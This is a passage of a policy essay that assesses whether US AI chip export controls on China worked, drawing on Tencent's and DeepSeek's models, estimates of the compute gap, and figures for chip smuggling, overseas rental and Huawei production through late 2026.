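In November 2024, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published the most direct statement of the futility argument, *Whack-a-Chip: The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024). They examined the code and papers that the Chinese technology company Tencent had published with its AI models.

Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released that month. Tencent reported in its documentation that it had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence. The model matched or beat other openly published models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on several standard tests. The researchers identified methods that had helped Tencent get more from its chips. The model was a *mixture of experts*, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text.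 Tencent also used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones for much of the calculation, and divided the model among many chips with software that limited the time the chips spent waiting for each other.

The researchers also found that Tencent had used restricted chips. In May 2024, Tencent disclosed that it had used A100s for an image model. A paper on a video-game model listed eight H100s. The paper no longer mentioned Tencent, but the company had been linked to what seemed to be an earlier version of the project. According to the researchers, Chinese companies generally got access to such chips by stockpiling them before a restriction, buying them through middlemen or subsidiaries, or renting computers from cloud companies.

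This is good evidence that a threshold like the one set in 2023 still let Chinese companies train strong models, but it does not support the word "futility" in the subtitle. The American government had chosen to allow H20s, so Tencent did not evade the controls by using them. Its use of H20s is better evidence about where the government set the threshold than about whether any threshold could work. The A100s might have been legal too, because Chinese companies could buy them freely until the autumn of 2022. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and the researchers themselves wrote that Chinese companies obtained restricted chips "in limited amounts".

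Gupta and colleagues also did not estimate how many H20s Tencent used, what the training cost, or what Tencent would have built with unlimited H100s. They did not compare Hunyuan-Large with the best models that American companies kept private, a comparison that matters if the controls were meant to preserve an American lead. American developers with better chips could use the same efficiency methods, since Google had introduced the 16-bit number format and Microsoft had introduced the software for dividing up the model.

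The paper's conclusion is milder than its subtitle. It calls the controls "less effective than Washington might like", which its evidence does support. It also suggests that the government train models on limited hardware to find out what Chinese developers could achieve. Such experiments would provide some of the missing evidence, since researchers could repeat them with better chips and measure the difference.

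### Do controls strengthen the other side?

James Lewis, a longtime writer on technology policy, makes a perversity claim as well as a futility claim. In an essay that he republished during the debate over selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Lewis, in *H200*, lists American controls that he thinks hurt the exporter:

- Tighter controls on machine tools in the 1980s drove American toolmakers out of business.
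- Restrictions on satellites and their parts led European governments to subsidise replacements, which manufacturers advertised as free of American controls.
- Refusals to sell drones to Turkey led it to build its own, which now compete with American ones.

He adds encryption, high-performance computers and satellite imagery, and concludes that AI chip controls will probably produce a stronger Chinese chip industry.

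Lewis's most persuasive case is satellites. Foreign companies used the absence of American parts as a selling point, so the controls must have mattered to customers. The encryption case is weaker. Lewis writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended. Some, such as Brokat, did win customers this way, but American companies still made more than half of the world's information technology sales in 1996. For machine tools, he does not say how American companies would have fared against foreign competitors without the controls. He also chose his cases to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how often controls fail. He mentions a few successes, such as protecting the know-how behind military jet engines, and accepts that controls can make an opponent's weapons more expensive and less capable, but he does not think this benefit justifies the damage.

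Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS and using data up to 2024, answers the perversity claim that controls push China to make its own chipmaking equipment. China was trying to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for individual types of machine. China's largest equipment companies increased their research spending very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and became a leading maker of electric cars, although the United States had not controlled exports in either industry.

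Allen did not deny that the controls changed Chinese behaviour, but he argued that wanting to replace foreign equipment is different from being able to. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it was reacting to what had happened to another Chinese company, ZTE. Yet in 2023, Chinese companies supplied only 9.6% by value of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, or 15% by another estimate, and almost all of it was for older generations of chips.

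These figures are strong evidence against the claim that controls had already produced a strong Chinese equipment industry. They are weaker evidence about the long run, which was the main concern of Kumar, Baums and Lewis. Allen also found clear harm to the United States. The three largest American equipment companies' sales to China were 1.6 times American equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, which suggests that the companies were increasingly supplying China from factories abroad. Industry sources told him that much of the shift had begun as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to goods exported from the United States.

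### Forecasts that change the rule

A forecaster who identifies a gap in a rule may help close it. In September 2023, Gupta and Reddie argued in another article that the bandwidth threshold was badly designed for the kinds of models people could train with chips below it. The bureau removed the threshold a month later. It credited press reports, public comments and intelligence in general terms, so there is no way to tell whether their article made a difference, but such criticism helped the bureau find the problem.

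Forecasts of workarounds are hard to score when the government can change the rule in response. Suppose someone had predicted in late 2022 that Chinese companies would go on buying chips nearly as good as the A100 because the rule did not cover chips with low bandwidth. The prediction would have been right for about a year, until the government changed the rule to fix that problem. It would have been a useful warning rather than a simple error, but the government's fix means it would not have been proof that regulation is futile.

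The fairest solution is to state the forecast conditionally. CSIS did this when it wrote that Huawei's AI chips could become much more attractive relative to Nvidia's if the performance thresholds stayed constant. The bureau changed the thresholds within weeks, so nobody could test that forecast. A forecaster who thinks regulators will respond too slowly should predict that separately, with a date.

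Critics such as Baums and the Berkeley researchers made the broader claim that every repair leaves another gap, hence the comparison with whack-a-mole. The test of that claim is how much processing power each workaround provides, not how many rounds there are. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing power, whereas the H20 had less than a third of the H100's. The 2023 rule therefore left Chinese buyers with a considerably worse substitute for training, even though Nvidia found a way to keep selling.

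One drawback of repeated revisions is that buyers learn to expect them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rules might change at least once a year, which gave Chinese companies a reason to buy early. By July 2024, the heads of two European equipment makers were telling investors that Chinese customers had bought machines faster than they could put them to use. A new rule does not affect products already delivered. The chips Nvidia shipped before the 2023 revision included H800s that the Chinese company DeepSeek later used to train its best-known models.

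## DeepSeek and the argument from efficiency, 2025

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that shares its chips with a trading firm, High-Flyer. In late December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight language model that came close to the best American models on many standard tests. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a version of V3 trained further in step-by-step reasoning. CTV News reported that DeepSeek's low costs made investors worry about the dominance of AI leaders such as Nvidia, whose shares fell about 17%.

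The releases also gave opponents of chip controls a new example of a workaround, this time a gain in efficiency. They argued that if good engineers can match American models with a fraction of the compute, withholding chips will not hold them back.

### What the reported costs covered

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or trial runs.

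R1 added little to the cost. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on V3.

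These sums cover only the price of renting chips for successful runs, and the company spent far more overall. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Popular comparisons often set the $6 million for one training run against American companies' whole budgets, which run to billions. Dario Amodei gave a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from his company, Anthropic, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

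DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and arrives at about 2.5 million. The similarity of the two figures does not prove that the company's account is true, but it means V3 needed no unexplained breakthrough.

### How the engineers saved compute

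Most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design that Tencent also used. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Zhao, Deng and colleagues calculated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that training took about 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, needed 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training took 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and 30.8 million, on better chips, for Llama. Since the two companies trained on similar amounts of text, the difference in operations per token explains most of the elevenfold gap. Llama's design also used a lot of computation, so the comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency.

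The engineers did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Short numbers cause rounding errors, which they limited by scaling the numbers in small groups and regularly moving running totals into a more precise format. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

Other choices were direct responses to the H800, whose links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. A mixture of experts requires a lot of communication between chips, because each token has to reach the chips that hold its experts. In V3's training, communication would have taken about as long as calculation. DeepSeek wrote scheduling software called DualPipe that lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while it sends another. It also restricted each token to experts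 on at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slow network between servers.

This workaround left less of each chip for calculation. Zhao and colleagues reported that communication tied up as many as 20 of the processing units on each chip. They also wrote that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept them to just over 2,000. The network's maximum size does not show how many chips DeepSeek would have bought. The statement is still unusually direct evidence that the controls limited them, because it comes from the engineers who built the workaround.

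### Did V3 defeat the controls?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* draws the modest conclusion from V3 that hardware controls cannot completely stop a country from developing models near the frontier. This is true, but the controls were futile only if DeepSeek would have done no better with all the chips it wanted.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought otherwise, saying in an interview published in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had some reason to exaggerate, since a chip shortage makes DeepSeek's achievement look greater, but his complaint fits what his engineers later wrote about their network.

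The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia delivered V3's H800s before the 2023 revision, so they were also legal. V3 therefore strongly suggests that the 2022 threshold was too loose, but it is only weak evidence about the stricter threshold that replaced it. The legality of DeepSeek's wider stock is less clear. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The United States had never allowed sales of the H100 to China, so smugglers or foreign data centres would have had to supply them. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the export rules.

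Amodei defended the controls by citing reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, counting H800s and H20s. He guessed that major American companies had two to three times as many. He argued that DeepSeek was therefore not much shorter of chips than its rivals, so its success did not show that shortages were harmless. This fairly answers the claim that clever engineering had replaced chips. It also implies that by January 2025 the controls had not yet created a large shortage at one of China's best AI companies, which weakens the claim that they held DeepSeek back.

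Amodei also argued that V3's cost was normal for its date. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. If an American model cost $40 million to train, an equally good one would cost about $10 million a year later. A model that needed half as much compute, as he generously judged V3 to need, would cost about $5 million, which is close to V3's reported $5.6 million. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, and he did not disclose the exact cost of his own company's model. But his argument does not depend much on the exact rate he guessed. If costs fell only 2.8-fold a year, the expected cost would be about $7 million, and V3 would be slightly ahead of the trend.

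Estimates of compute support the efficiency argument better than the dollar figures do. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An updated V3 from March 2025, trained with about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, scored 136.5. Grok 3, which the American company xAI had released a month earlier, scored 138.7 after about a hundred times as many operations, and the margins of error overlap. A skilled team can evidently make up for a very large shortage of compute against a less efficient rival, but it cannot rely on every rival staying inefficient, particularly after publishing its own methods.

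That publication also weakens the perversity claim that controls made China stronger by forcing it to innovate. The H800's slow links led DeepSeek to write better communication software, but American companies could read about it and use whatever helped them. Amodei doubted that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. Developers with plenty of chips also want to save compute, because they can use what they save to build a better model.

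### How a short delay can hide a large shortage

*Effective compute* is the amount of compute a developer has multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If two developers make equal efficiency gains, the ratio of their effective compute does not change. Suppose a leader has eight times as many chips as a follower, and both double their efficiency every eight months. After eight months, each has twice as much effective compute as before, and the leader still has eight times as much as the follower.

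Efficiency gains do bring any fixed level of capability closer for both the leader and the follower. The follower needs eight times its current effective compute, or three doublings, to reach the leader's present level. If efficiency doubles every eight months and both chip stocks stay constant, that takes 24 months.

Developers' chip stocks have grown. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010. If both sides' compute grows at that rate while their efficiency doubles every eight months, effective compute grows by 1/6 + 1/8 = 7/24 of a doubling each month. It then doubles about every 3.4 months, and three doublings take about 10.3 months.

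The follower is now only about ten months behind, although it still has just an eighth of the leader's chips. A sixteenfold shortage would add only 3.4 months. In a fast-moving field, a severe shortage can produce a delay that sounds trivial, because the leader makes so much progress each month.

The result depends surprisingly little on the rate of efficiency gains, which researchers have measured in several ways. This table applies the calculation to different estimates, always with an eightfold shortage:

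| Estimate of efficiency gains | Doubling time | Delay, constant chip stocks | Delay, compute doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's guess for 2025: 4-fold a year | 6 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Language models: 22,000-fold in ten years | 8.3 months | 25 months | 10 months |
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 27 months | 11 months |
| Paper by Amodei's team, 2020: 1.68-fold a year | 16 months | 48 months | 13 months |

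Amodei's guess includes some gains from hardware, so it may count part of the growth in compute twice. But when compute is also growing quickly, even a large difference in estimates of efficiency changes the estimated delay by only a few months.

Efficiency gains will eventually defeat a policy of permanent denial, whatever the ratio, but equal gains leave the leader's advantage in effective compute intact.

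### Who gains most from efficiency

In 2023, Pilz and colleagues described two effects of falling training costs. The *access effect* lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* lets everyone get a better model for the same money, so those who spend most remain ahead and tend to discover new capabilities first.

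They identified an important exception for tasks with a ceiling beyond which better performance is impossible or useless. Software has recognised more than 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a leader gains nothing from extra compute and everyone else catches up. The same would be true of a weapon design that required only a certain quality of model. A chip control could then preserve a wide lead in general AI but fail to prevent that particular use, much as clusters gave weapons designers enough computing power without matching the best supercomputers.

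Their basic model assumes that everyone shares equally in efficiency gains, though they acknowledge this is often false. Large developers can hire more researchers and increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek described its methods in detail and released its weights. American companies could therefore use DeepSeek's discoveries more easily than DeepSeek could use theirs, which would tend to widen the American lead.

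Scale may also favour the leader. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests how much various innovations help at different amounts of training compute, and finds that some hardly matter in a small model but save a lot of compute in a large one. For models trained with about 10^16 operations, a tiny amount, methods may have become only 20 times more efficient in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from hardware. At large scale, the estimate is about 3,360-fold, or a doubling roughly every ten months.

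If this held between American and Chinese companies, the company with more chips would also get more out of each chip. But V3 used several hundred million times the compute of those tiny models, so it was already large enough to benefit from such innovations. The study's small-scale experiments cannot show whether an eightfold difference between two very large training runs matters in the same way.

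Other efficiency gains favour companies with fewer resources. DeepSeek's communication software helped a company with H800s more than one whose chips already had fast links, so it reduced DeepSeek's handicap without giving it a lead. New training methods can also help smaller companies for a while. When DeepSeek made R1, developers had only just begun using *reinforcement learning*, a kind of trial and error, to teach models to reason. Amodei wrote that raising spending on this stage from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to compete. He expected this to change quickly as the leaders increased their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation also lets a company that is behind benefit from compute that another company paid for.

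None of this research gives a net figure for how efficiency gains divide between American and Chinese developers. Equal gains are a reasonable starting assumption, but the evidence does not establish them.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It measured each gap by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score on the capabilities index.

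The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure for a newer model. In May 2026, it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (CAISI, 2026). On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to publish, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained on.

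Other analysts report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

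A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months can both be correct. On an easy test, the leader is already near 100% and has no room to pull away. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the best American model it tested, show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| University-run maths contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
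| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The gap averages 4.5 points across the maths and science tests and 36.5 points across the programming and hacking tests.

The Chinese company Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 raised the same difficulty. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted it with estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable until early 2027. People who had predicted a comfortable American lead were too confident, but K3 had not quite caught up. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that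 K3 ranked first in a test of website programming but solved only about 39% of a set of extremely hard maths problems, on which some American models scored close to 90%. British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

By late November 2026, the news had changed again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months and named export controls as one of the causes. A conclusion about the controls based on the latest model release can be out of date within weeks.

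### What the gap reveals about the controls

The seven-month lag between Chinese and American developers does not show how large the gap would have been without controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the October 2022 rules, so it has no baseline from before them. The lag is a success for the controls if Chinese developers would otherwise have been level with American ones by now, but not if differences in money, experience or data would have left them seven months behind anyway.

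The lag is also a poor measure of the chip shortage. In the model with growing compute, a four-month lag corresponds to a shortage of about 2.2 times, a seven-month lag to about four times, and a 14-month lag to about 17 times. Other factors also affect the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If compute alone determined the lag, a tenfold shortage would produce a lag of more than 11 months. The measured lags are mostly shorter, so Chinese developers may be using compute more efficiently or borrowing more from American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported that analysts cited both explanations.

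Tests of the best model also don't measure quantity. A control can limit how many copies of the model a country runs, or how many research ideas it tries out, without changing the model's score.

The record does count against the strongest claim made for the controls, that they could stop Chinese developers' progress by cutting off their compute. Suppose Chinese developers had been seven months behind when the rules began, and their compute had then stopped growing while American compute kept doubling every six months. With equal efficiency gains, they would have been about 28 months behind three years later. The largest gap Epoch AI recorded was 14 months. Either Chinese developers kept getting much more compute, from whatever source, or other advantages made up for the shortage.

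## Chip export controls, 2025 to late 2026: what supply and enforcement data show

Chinese AI companies can get compute in four ways: buying foreign chips that the US government allows, buying smuggled ones, renting chips in other countries, or buying from Chinese makers. In 2026, researchers published estimates for all four. The estimates have wide ranges, but they give some idea of how much of the shortage the workarounds filled.

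### Rules that loosened and tightened

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and a January 2026 rule let officials approve exports case by case. By then, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

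Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated in early November 2026 that about 40,000 had. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 more waiting in Hong Kong. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, although it had sold $2.4 billion worth under licence in the third quarter. At $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 chips, so either Grunewald's estimate is too low or many of the chips had not reached the mainland.

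Two days later, a new American rule on renting chips took effect. Chinese companies had been using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop them from getting round the controls this way. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

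### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody has a register of smuggled chips, so every total depends on a guess about how many investigators missed. Most researchers convert different chip models into *H100 equivalents* by comparing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second with the number an H100 can perform.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
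| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | None given |

Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first estimate in a paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. Journalists had found some 70 to 100 sellers. The range is so wide because each seller might sell anywhere from a couple of hundred to 12,000 chips a year.

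ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* projected a 2025 median of 240,000 H100 equivalents from the CNAS figure for 2024. It raised that median to 312,000 because of one case, in which American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip diversion. For the first, it listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which totaled about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then assumed that investigators detect roughly a quarter of all diversion, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated sales inside China using a version of the CNAS method, which gave 700,000.

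Two cases make up almost 90% of Epoch AI's list, and one of them has since become less certain. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 chips from Nvidia, and an Nvidia audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia and Megaspeed are right, the list shrinks by about two fifths. But The Information, citing two people, has reported that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald notes that nobody knows how far these overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

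The three estimates that use H100 equivalents or chip counts agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS approach for half of its calculation.

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that more chips leave the factories than turn up in known data centres outside China. It also uses trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China.

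Ordinary servers can take the same route legally, so the mismatch alone does not prove smuggling. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, so Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips. They estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of it might be licensed H200s, which Chinese statistics would also list as Taiwanese if the servers were built in Taiwan.

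Converting gigawatts into a number of chips requires an assumption about power per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a figure of up to 1.5 million chips for 1.5 gigawatts, or one kilowatt each. The Super Micro case provides a check. Grunewald writes that its $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as about 141,000 H100 equivalents. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power up to 2.1 million H100 equivalents, well above the top of Epoch AI's range.

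The trade data alone imply much less. By the same measure, $11 billion of servers is about 620,000 H100 equivalents. Adding these to Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives nearly 1.3 million by late 2026. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on private sources and on a supply-chain model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of smuggling's share of world supply, but the controls were meant to limit China's supply.

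How much smuggling offset the H20 restriction of 2025 depends on whether the chips are measured by dollar value or processing power. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s in a little over a year, or more than $1 billion a month. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of chips during the three months of the restriction, which replaced less than a third of the lost trade by value. But many of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's powerful B200s, so they replaced nearly all of the lost processing power. Epoch AI puts them at about 44,000 H100 equivalents, close to what the H20 trade had supplied in a typical quarter. However, smugglers would have brought in some B200s even without the restriction, and the H20's fast memory made it better at running models than its processing score suggests.

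### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent a chip that it was not allowed to import, if neither the chip's owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers had signed contracts for five to seven years.

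Estimates of the total are even less certain than those for smuggling. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. Its median is about 1 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure is all the advanced AI chips sold since 2022, minus those belonging to companies that do not rent them out, those sold to China, and those that American AI developers were using. Chinese companies could have rented that many if they had outbid everyone else, but King thought the true figure was probably near the bottom of the range.

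Carnegie reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on rented chips, which is evidence against ChinaTalk's doubt that such chips were much use for large-scale training. ChinaTalk's concern was the delay in sending data over long distances, but training data can be copied to the data centre beforehand, and chips in the same building can exchange results without sending anything to China.

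Renting was therefore a better workaround than smuggling in that it was legal, it gave access to the newest chips, and the data centre's owner could get Nvidia's support. It was also growing fast. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies' rented compute would rise from 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, according to Kok and colleagues.

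A workaround that depends on large, visible buildings is easier to regulate than one that depends on couriers. ChinaTalk assumed that Chinese developers need a training cluster of about 128,000 H100 equivalents. To stay under the new threshold, a company would have to spread that cluster over roughly 170 data centres, and it could not connect them, because the rule counts linked data centres as one.

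The rule had been in force for only 16 days by 5 December 2026, so nobody can yet say how well it works. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) shows that companies had been trying to reserve capacity before American politicians closed the route. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

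### What Chinese factories produce

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and its chips are much more powerful. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute.

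The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar percentage using a different method. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time, and two million in 2026. Huawei's compute still fell from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026, and CFR expected it to fall to 2% in 2027. Analysts had underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but Nvidia's rate of improvement mattered more.

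Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly compensates by connecting up to 384 chips in one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. Huawei's chip also compares better when memory speed matters more than arithmetic, as it often does when people run a trained model. If the better version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Nvidia also has more mature software, an advantage these figures don't include.

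Memory is the main obstacle to making more. An AI chip needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and Chinese companies still make little of it. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production as follows:

- 750,000 chips with slower, ordinary memory
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled earlier
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
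- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC made more than 2.9 million processor dies that reached Huawei in violation of the export controls, and Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. Many chips counted as domestic substitutes are therefore partly the product of diversion. Because the supply of these dies is limited, such chips are only partial evidence for the forecast that China will replace foreign chips.

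ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100 equivalents in all, 78% of them from Huawei. The next largest suppliers are Alibaba's chip company T-Head, with about 70,500, and Cambricon, with 44,000.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from an estimated 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, as quoted by Kok and colleagues. These shares are a poor measure of compute. ChinaTalk counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77, so Nvidia could sell more chips than Huawei and still supply less processing power.

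### How much of the gap the workarounds filled

ChinaTalk's estimates, which run roughly to the end of 2025, can be added together:

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
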